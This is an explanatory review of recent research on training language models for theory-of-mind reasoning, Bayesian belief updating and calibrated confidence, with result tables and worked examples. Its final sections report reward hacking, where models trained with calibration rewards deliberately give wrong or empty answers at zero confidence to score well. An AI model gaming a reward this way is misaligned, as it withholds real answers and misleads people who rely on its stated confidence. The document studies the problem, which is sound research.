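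### Training on the datasets that passed

Zhong and colleagues then compared training methods on the four datasets that passed their audit. The table gives accuracy in percent for 7B models, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, answer only | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
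| ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| MMToM | 45.0 | 74.3 | – | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3 | 75.2 | – | 81.1 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning did best throughout. On OpenToM's questions about places and objects, it beat supervised fine-tuning only on second-order questions, scoring 87.7% against 77.3%. Both methods scored 95% on first-order questions. Second-order questions on OpenToM thus stayed harder after training, as they should.

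These scores are in-distribution, so the researchers also tried several kinds of out-of-distribution test. All figures are percentages, and "edited" means they changed a few words of each story to reverse the right answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
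| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM, edited | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |
| ToMATO | ToMATO, edited | 68.0 | 73.8 | 85.3 |

The edited stories are a good test of whether a model relies on the details that matter. If a is a model's accuracy on the original stories and c its accuracy on the edited ones, then at least a + c − 1 of the pairs must be right both times. Among the stories it originally got right, the share it still gets right after the edit is therefore at least

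(a + c − 1) / a.

On OpenToM, this figure is 0.79 for reinforcement learning and 0.59 for supervised fine-tuning. As an example of an edit, Zhong and colleagues change "like" to "dislike", which tests attention to what a character wants. Changing whether the character saw the object move would test reasoning about belief more directly.

GPT-5 rewrote OpenToM's household stories to take place in hospitals, museums and airports without changing their logic. On the rewritten stories, the model trained by reinforcement learning lost only about 1 point on average, while the one trained by supervised fine-tuning lost 7.

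The results across datasets are the closest match to Sarangi and Salam's experiment, and they are weaker. Training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by only 2.9 points. The gain on ExploreToM was 9 points, but simple rules can mostly solve that dataset, so the gain may not come from better reasoning about belief.

### Poor data or a limited method

Zhong and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the data. Their strongest evidence is that training on ExploreToM lowered Hi-ToM scores with every method, while training on OpenToM using reinforcement learning with reasoning improved scores on two other datasets. They think the difference in data also explains why supervised fine-tuning did so well in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

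But the method partly explains why the data matter so much, because a reward for correct answers reinforces any rule that produces them. Mixing datasets doesn't necessarily help. A rule about who leaves a room is useless for most FANToM questions, yet the model that Sarangi and Salam trained on all three datasets scored 81% on Hi-ToM and 92% on FANToM without improving on OpenToM. The datasets look so different that a model could easily learn a separate rule for each.

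The cleaner datasets also contain many questions about what people want, intend or feel, so the best results for this training come partly from questions that aren't about belief. Zhong and colleagues found that questions a model can answer by tracking objects, which include most questions about false beliefs, are especially prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions are more resistant. On ToMATO, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 points on intentions and 3.3 on desires, but by only 1.3 on beliefs. On OpenToM, one of the largest gains, 11 points, was on characters' attitudes.

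It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning itself. The supervised models learned only to state an answer, and reinforcement learning without written reasoning did worse than they did on both OpenToM and ToMATO, so reinforcement learning helped only when combined with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues didn't try supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, because they considered such examples expensive to collect. Developers could avoid that expense by having the model write many responses and fine-tuning it on those that reach the right answer. Until supervised fine-tuning on reasoning is tested, one can't tell whether practice at reasoning would be enough without reinforcement learning.

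The papers' results are hard to compare because the same model has different scores before training. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 52.2% on Hi-ToM in Lu and colleagues' paper, 44.4% in Sarangi and Salam's and 43.6% in Zhong and colleagues'. Some of the difference arises because Lu and colleagues included factual questions. On OpenToM the starting scores are 59.2% and 46.4%, again for different selections of questions. A gain of three points on a new dataset is small compared with such differences. The models trained in all three papers were Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may generalise better from the same data.

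The evidence suggests that poor data is the main reason the Hi-ToM and ExploreToM results didn't generalise, but it doesn't show that good data would produce a general skill at tracking beliefs. Showing that would take a set of false-belief stories that the known rules can't solve, including stories of the third order and above. Zhong and colleagues stopped at the second order because every deeper dataset they knew of contained serious shortcuts.

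Another option is to reward more than the final answer. Zhong and colleagues found that about half of their model's mistakes came from losing track of the relevant person or object, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. They added a reward for correctly naming whose mind the question is about, and what that person is thinking about, at every level of nesting. This raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO.

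Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, address a different weakness, in which a model correctly infers what someone believes but doesn't use this to predict what that person will do. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write short if-then rules connecting what a person perceives with how the person acts. One such rule might be that if someone didn't see an object move, she will look for it in its old place. Across four benchmarks, this method worked better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or training with ordinary written reasoning. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters also helped GPT-4o-mini, which had received none of the training. This shows that one model's rules can help another model, but not that a model can apply a skill to a new kind of task.

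### How current models do without this training

Frontier models now do fairly well on the classic false-belief tasks. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted 46 kinds of psychological test into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 22 models. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80% overall, even though every model was told to answer without written reasoning. On most questions of the older types, which include the standard false-belief tasks, accuracy averaged between 90% and 100% across the 22 models.

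Average accuracy was about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. Some of that gap may come from the questions, because the human annotators agreed with each other on only 72% of the second-order questions, compared with 96% for simple false beliefs about location. More surprisingly, GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests the link between seeing something and knowing about it. Young children usually master this, and the same model scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions. GPT-5.1 had also helped write many of the benchmark's questions, which could have made them easier for it.

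*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) also found that models have trouble tracking who knows what. It asks a model to list the facts of a story and what each character believes. On 895 short stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of ordinary questions correctly, but its lists had an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. When given a correct list and asked whether each belief was private, shared or public, each of the ten models got between 56% and 75% right. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was absent.

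The exact scores on the lists deserve some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. On a small set of stories where people wrote the reference lists, Claude scored only 72.9, so a model could lose many points by disagreeing with Claude about which beliefs are worth listing. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

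## Training a model to update degrees of belief

In false-belief stories, a character either holds a belief or doesn't. Developers can also compute correct answers for degrees of belief, because probability theory determines how much a belief should change when new evidence comes in.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a travel agent has two types of customer, thrifty and ordinary, in equal numbers. Thrifty customers pick the cheapest flight 90% of the time and ordinary ones 30% of the time. A new customer picks the cheapest flight. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is thrifty:

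P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis that she is thrifty and E is her choice. P(H), the prior, is the probability of H before the evidence, and P(H | E), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the chance of her choice if she is thrifty. P(E) is the chance of her choice overall, so the posterior is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

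If she picks the cheapest flight again, 0.75 becomes the new prior, and the posterior rises to 0.675 / 0.75 = 0.90.

Odds make the arithmetic easier. A thrifty customer is three times as likely as an ordinary one to make a cheap choice, so each cheap choice triples the odds that the customer is thrifty, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. An ordinary customer is seven times as likely as a thrifty one to make an expensive choice, so each expensive choice divides the odds by seven. Two cheap choices and one expensive choice, in any order, give odds of 9:7, or a probability of 0.56.

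Even an ideal reasoner will often guess wrong. After two cheap choices, the chance that the customer's next choice is also cheap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The agent should recommend the cheapest flight and expect to be wrong 16% of the time.

### An ideal assistant for booking flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes a training method built around a similar problem. A language model plays a travel agent and a program plays a customer. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the customer prefers, but not why.

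Each flight has four features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The program gives each customer a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and a negative weight means that she prefers low values. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible customers, excluding the one whose weights are all 0. A customer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total.

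For example, a customer might have a weight of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration, and ignore the other features. A cheap, slow flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.8 scores −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. An expensive, fast one with a price of 0.7 and a duration of 0.1 scores −0.7 − 0.05 = −0.75, so she prefers the cheap one. A customer with the two weights swapped would score the flights −0.9 and −0.45 and prefer the fast one. A customer who picks the cheap flight therefore can't have the swapped weights.

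The Bayesian assistant is a program that applies Bayes' rule to all 624 possible customers. It first gives them equal probability. The likelihood of a choice is 1 for customers who would have made it and 0 for the rest, so each update removes some customers and shares the probability among those that remain. The assistant then averages the weights of the remaining customers and recommends the flight that scores highest on that average.

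After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant and eight language models, none of which is current, on 100 new sets of flights without feedback. The assistant matched the customer's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, where random guessing would give 33%. The best language model, Llama 3.3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and five of the eight improved by three percentage points or less. People who played the agent for 48 of the customers improved from 39% to 47%.

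Neither written reasoning nor having thirty rounds instead of five made much difference to Gemma 2 9B's accuracy. Even when the researchers told it what the Bayesian assistant had concluded about the customer, it recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. It therefore had trouble both with updating and with turning known preferences into a recommendation, and fine-tuning could raise its score by improving either skill.

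### Why a wrong guess can teach more than the right answer

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 6,240 dialogues, ten for each customer. In what they call oracle teaching, the model learns to recommend the flight the customer chooses. In Bayesian teaching, it learns to recommend the Bayesian assistant's guess, which is often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the customer's choice, including on two tasks not used in training.

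| Model | Fine-tuned on | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five | Hotels, after five | Shopping, after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Nothing | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | True choices | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Assistant's guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | True choices | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Assistant's guesses | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
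| Qwen2.5 7B | Nothing | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | True choices | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Assistant's guesses | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |
| Bayesian assistant | – | 58 | 81 | 81 | – |

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, written for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that they expected the assistant's guesses to teach a model to maintain uncertainty. The travel agent's customers show how this could work. Before a new customer has chosen anything, the chance that she will pick the cheapest flight is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so an ideal assistant recommends that flight to every new customer. In 40 of every 100 dialogues the customer picks something else, and oracle teaching then pushes the model towards a more expensive flight, although nothing in the dialogue so far could have predicted that choice. The assistant's guess depends only on evidence that the model can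 also see, so the model is always taught the same answer for the same evidence.

With unlimited data, this advantage should shrink, because a model trained on enough true choices would learn that 60% of new customers pick the cheapest flight. But Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement with more examples, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the advantage.

They also tested two other explanations on Gemma. One was that wrong answers of any kind prevent a model from memorising its training data. To test this, they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong ones, roughly matching the assistant's error rate. Gemma reached only 45% after five rounds, so it had learned something from the assistant's mistakes that it did not learn from random ones.

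The other explanation was that the assistant benefited from a correct prior, since the 624 customers were equally common. The researchers therefore gave one assistant Gemma's own prior about customers and another the opposite prior. Models trained on these assistants' guesses reached 71% and 66%, compared with 76% for the equal prior and 61% for oracle teaching. A correct prior helped, but Bayesian teaching did better than oracle teaching even without one.

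### How far the skill travels

The main flight test is close to the training data. The flights are new, but all 624 customers also appeared in the training dialogues.

The transfer test most similar to the training task used between two and eight features instead of four, including some absent from training, such as the number of bags. Both kinds of fine-tuning still helped a great deal, and Bayesian teaching helped more. As the number of features grew, the trained models fell only moderately further behind the Bayesian assistant.

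The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. Hotels have four features, and the customers again add up weighted values. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma closed 89% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the assistant's on flights, but 66% on hotels. The model therefore lost some of its skill when the vocabulary changed, even though the mathematics was the same.

Web shopping is the task furthest from training. The products are real and have written descriptions, and the customers have goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Nobody could list every possible customer, so there is no Bayesian assistant to compare with. Qiu and colleagues instead fine-tuned models directly on shopping dialogues, and these models scored between 81% and 84%. Bayesian teaching on flights gave 48% to 68% of the improvement from direct training. It clearly beat oracle teaching for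 Gemma and Llama, but the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant.

In all three models, about two thirds of the final gain on shopping was already there after one round. Some of that early gain may come from better use of the customer's first choice, and some from better recommendations once a preference is known. The remaining third is clearer evidence of better updating, because the trained models improved more between the first and fifth rounds than the untrained ones did.

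Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models did well with these people from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but only the fine-tuned models improved over the rounds. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, which limited every assistant's score. On these human choices, the models trained by Bayesian teaching did better than the Bayesian assistant.

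This is possible because the assistant assumes that customers never choose wrongly. One careless choice can remove the customer's real preferences from its list, and no later evidence can restore them. In a separate test with simulated customers who chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time, the trained Gemma model, which imitates the assistant only approximately, also did better than the assistant.

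The transfer tests support a narrower claim than Van Steenkiste and Linzen's suggestion that models "can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". In every test, the model is given someone's choices among options over several rounds and predicts the next choice. None tests whether the model updates better on evidence about a medical claim, or about what another person believes.

### Whether the trained model holds the beliefs

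A model could make the assistant's recommendations without estimating anyone's preferences. Qiu and colleagues found a sign of this in Qwen. They asked each model questions as a customer, such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and applied the assistant's decision rule to its answers to compute recommendations. After Bayesian teaching, the recommendations computed from Gemma's and Llama's answers were right 72% of the time, nearly as often as the models' own recommendations. Those computed from Qwen's answers were right 36% of the time, barely better than chance, although Qwen's own recommendations were right 68% of the time.

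Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the same trained models more closely. Their team includes Qiu and Linzen, so this is not an independent replication. They set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker, each more demanding than the one before:

1. It acts as the Bayesian assistant would.
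2. Its activations represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Those beliefs affect its recommendations.
4. It turns the beliefs into recommendations in the way the theory prescribes, by favouring the option with the highest expected value.

Most of their results are for Gemma. In the fifth round of new dialogues, the model trained by Bayesian teaching agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained by oracle teaching 69%. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires. Replacing one of the customer's choices with a random one also made no significant difference, but replacing three lowered agreement significantly. The researchers expected this because such evidence makes the assistant's own predictions uncertain.

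When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The oracle-trained model gave 48% and 26%, so its errors were less closely related to how good the options were. The Bayes-trained model's uncertainty also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the oracle-trained model.

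Averaged over all the dialogues, the Bayes-trained model gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74, and the oracle-trained model gave its choice 0.72. Qiu and colleagues' tests suggest that the Bayes-trained model matches the customer's choice about 76% of the time and the oracle-trained model about 61%. By this comparison, the Bayes-trained model is about as confident as it should be on average, and the oracle-trained model is overconfident. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different test items.

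For the second requirement, the researchers trained probes to read the assistant's beliefs about each feature from the models' activations. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Treating all five weights as equally likely would score 0.62 or more on every feature. For the beliefs held before the fifth choice, the best reading scored 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. The information appeared between layers 15 and 25 of Gemma's 42 layers. Probes could also read the size and direction of the latest update there, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.53. The same probes found almost none of this information in the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have added it.

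However, the model did not behave more like the assistant in dialogues where the probes read the beliefs more accurately. The researchers therefore altered the beliefs directly to test the condition that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use".

### Changing and swapping beliefs

To make the model "believe" that a customer wanted short flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged its activations over the 500 training examples where the assistant was most convinced of this. They then blended the average into the model's activations after the fourth round's feedback. If the same change of belief would alter the assistant's recommendation, the model should switch to the assistant's new choice. Otherwise, it should keep its answer. The score averages the model's accuracy on these two kinds of case, so a model that never changed its answer would score 0.5.

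The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model scored 0.52. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The oracle-trained model therefore contained information about preferences that it hardly seemed to use. However, the researchers had chosen the layers and words to alter for the Bayes-trained model, which may have put the oracle-trained model at a disadvantage.

Next they swapped the averages between the two models. The oracle-trained model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it used the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, and the Bayes-trained model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it used the oracle-trained model's. The quality of the beliefs therefore matters, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the oracle-trained model did much worse than the Bayes-trained one even with the same beliefs.

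A further experiment tested how well each model uses its beliefs, separately from how good those beliefs are. The researchers read each model's beliefs with the probes and used the assistant's exact rule to choose a flight from them. This raised agreement with the assistant by only two points, to 86%, for the Bayes-trained model, and by nine points, to 78%, for the oracle-trained model. The Bayes-trained model thus uses its beliefs almost as well as the exact rule does, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves or from the probes' failure to read them fully.

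Tsvilodub and colleagues consider the third and fourth requirements only partly met. For the third, a score of 0.77 means that in many cases the recommendation did not follow the altered belief, usually because the model kept its old answer. Changing a single position in a single layer had no effect, and neither did altering the beliefs in the upper layers, though the probes could still read them there. The experiments test the fourth requirement by comparing the model's choices with those of the exact rule, but a different calculation could give similar choices, and nobody has yet identified the steps by which the model works out expected value.

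The model may not update its beliefs round by round. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether one revises a belief after each choice or combines all the choices at the end. The researchers blocked parts of the attention mechanism to restrict the model to one method at a time. Agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model had to combine everything at the end, and to 56% when it had to carry a belief forward. The model's usual method seems closer to combining the choices at the end, but neither description fits well.

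The results for other models are weaker. Altering beliefs had some effect on Llama but almost none on Qwen. Letting the exact rule use Qwen's beliefs raised agreement by a similar amount after Bayesian teaching (seven points) and oracle teaching (six points). The Qwen results, including its near-random statements about preferences, suggest that Bayesian teaching can produce much of the right behaviour without the beliefs that should explain it.

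### When the hypotheses and evidence are less tidy

The flight task suits Bayes' rule unusually well. The programmers know every possible customer, the customer's choices are always relevant and nearly always honest, and a computer can calculate the exact update. Real questions often have none of these advantages.

Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses on the list. A customer who books whichever flight her colleague is taking has no fixed weights for price or duration, but the assistant will still try to fit weights to her choices and may become confident in them. A good travel agent would notice that none of the usual explanations worked and think of another. The shopping results show that a trained model can help where nobody has listed the hypotheses, but they don't show whether it can recognise that all its hypotheses are wrong.

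A model trained on this task also doesn't have to judge whether something is evidence. Kim and colleagues tested this with school science questions. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 with no supporting text and 0.986 with a good explanation. Text from a different question should have left confidence unchanged, but lowered it to 0.861. When the researchers added sentences contradicting half of a good explanation, confidence was 0.977, almost as high as without the contradictions. GPT-4o is old, but a newer model trained only on flight choices would get no practice with such cases.

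Computing the right update is harder when evidence can mislead. To train an assistant that allows for careless customers, the programmer has to decide how often customers are careless. If a customer with certain preferences picks the best flight 90% of the time, a surprising choice makes those preferences less likely but doesn't rule them out. A different rate would give a different posterior from the same dialogue, so the training labels would depend on the programmer's guess even though they look exact.

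### When there is no agreed prior

People often disagree about the starting probability as well. Suppose a second travel agent believes that only one customer in ten is thrifty, so she starts with odds of 1:9. After two cheap choices, her odds are 1:1, a probability of 0.5, while the first agent's probability is 0.9. After four cheap choices, her probability is 0.90 and the first agent's is 0.99.

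The agents disagree about how likely each conclusion is, but they agree that every cheap choice should triple the odds. A developer could therefore train a model on how much the evidence should change a belief without specifying where the belief should start. This works only if people agree about the likelihoods, as they might for a medical test with a known error rate but not for many disputes about history or politics. Qiu and colleagues' version of Bayesian teaching still requires choosing a prior, because the assistant's guesses depend on one. Their experiments with unusual priors show that this choice affects how well the trained model performs.

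Another way to test a model is to check it against itself. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between models' updates and those expected under Bayes' rule. Across five model families, larger and more capable models had higher correlations. But a high correlation doesn't show that the updates are the right size, because a model that always updated half as much as it should could still have a perfect correlation.

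In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a different test of consistency, the martingale property, which requires the average of a reasoner's possible future beliefs to equal her present belief. The travel agent's beliefs about her first customer satisfy it. She starts with a probability of 0.5 that the customer is thrifty. There is a 60% chance that the customer will pick the cheapest flight, which would raise that probability to 0.75, and a 40% chance that the customer will pick another, which would lower it to 0.125. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. If the agent could predict that her belief would rise on average, she should have raised it already.

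The researchers test a language model by having it answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. These answers contain no new information about the world, so the probabilities the model gives to the options shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. On a common-sense question, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift.

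Kim, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a penalty for drifting. They report that this made the models' probabilities more coherent and better calibrated without lowering accuracy. The penalty doesn't require a correct answer or an agreed prior, so it can be used on disputed questions. But like the consistency training used against sycophancy, it can't correct a model that is consistently wrong.

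## Training a model on its own confidence and knowledge

A penalty for drifting makes a model's probabilities consistent with one another, but making them accurate requires comparing the model's answers with correct ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already makes this comparison, so developers can also have the model state its confidence in each answer and reward it for confidence that matches its accuracy.

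### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into ten bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model that says "90%" a hundred times and is right 70 times has an error of 0.2.

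The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (q − z)² for a single answer, where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model which always states its own average accuracy has no calibration error. So they also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

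| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Average Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The Brier score improves both when a model becomes better calibrated and when it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

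The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gets 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it isn't penalised for presenting a guess as a certainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. When they then asked the model how confident it was, it nearly always gave a figure between 90% and 100%. On other datasets, answers with 80% to 90% stated confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

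### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

R = z − (q − z)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last expression is highest when q = p, where it equals p². If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it earns on average 0.49 by stating a confidence of 0.7, 0.40 by stating 1, and 0.45 by stating 0.5.

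The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. An honest model earns 0.49 on average for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but only 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. It therefore can't gain by choosing an answer that is unlikely to be right but whose chance of being right is easy to estimate.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one of the two from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. Accuracy is in percent.

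| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

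RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its error was less than half that of the model trained with the correctness reward. A general drop in confidence could explain part of that improvement, but not the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68. The model seems to have become better at telling which of its answers were wrong, even on unfamiliar kinds of question. Still, its calibration error on these datasets was 0.21, seven times the error on HotpotQA, so anyone who took its stated confidence literally would be misled.

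Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from writing an analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. When they asked the model trained for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its errors were still 0.34 and 0.39.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR produced a lower calibration error than the correctness reward, both on mathematics (0.10 against 0.26) and on other subjects (0.25 against 0.49). Its accuracy on other subjects was slightly lower, at 50.9% against 52.5%. A version that began with supervised fine-tuning on written analyses was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%. The researchers read its outputs and found that it often worked out the right answer, then entered an unrelated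 number in the answer field. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the mathematics experiment with weaker results. RLCR reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 on mathematics and from 0.50 to 0.20 on unfamiliar subjects. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lee and Lee's tests included competition problems that Damani and colleagues had not used, which may explain why their calibration errors were higher. The improvement in calibration on unfamiliar subjects held up well, but RLCR did not preserve accuracy in every model.

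### Earning as much by being wrong

RLCR gives a reward of 0 to any answer with a stated confidence of 0, even a right one, since 1 − (1 − 0)² = 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overlap between right and wrong answers lets a model fail without penalty by reporting a confidence of 0.

Despite the overlap, a model that reports its confidence honestly still earns more under RLCR by trying than by giving up, but on hard questions the advantage is tiny. If its chance of being right is p, it earns p² on average by trying and 0 by giving up. With a 10% chance, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 under the correctness reward. Training could easily fail to reinforce so small an advantage.

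A model can stop answering questions correctly if its training doesn't reward correctness. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the Brier score as its only reward. The model answered at most 0.03% of questions correctly on each of their four datasets. Damani and colleagues had already seen the same collapse. Their model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration error was 0.00.

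Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough relative to the penalty. Tan and colleagues prove that subtracting the Brier score once is safe, in the sense that a model never earns more on average by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. If one subtracts it twice, an honest model earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p,

which is negative whenever p is below one half. For any question it would probably get wrong, the model then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Using a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score creates the same problem when p is below about 0.65, because that penalty has no upper limit.

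The experiments mostly matched the theory. With the correctness reward, accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed was 62.7% on easy questions and 21.0% on hard ones. With the single penalty, as in RLCR, it was about the same, at 63.2% and 20.3%. With the doubled penalty, it fell to 53.0% and 9.6%, because the model gave up, mainly on the questions it was least likely to get right. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty gave up on nearly everything.

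But Xuan and colleagues saw RLCR's reward cause a collapse in practice. They trained models to search a copy of Wikipedia before answering, starting from the same Qwen2.5 model that Tan and colleagues used. The table shows RLCR's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from the training data.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
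| RLCR | 22.3 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier penalty | 44.5 | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Fixed margin for right answers | 45.5 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR's calibration looks excellent here, but accuracy halved, and Xuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model exploited the reward. A model can easily achieve a low calibration error and a high AUROC by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. The effect varied between models. With the 7-billion-parameter version, RLCR raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 61.1% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 40.7% to 24.4% on a question set that was not in the training data. Xuan and colleagues suspect that search makes the problem worse because it gives a model noisy information and many more ways to fail.

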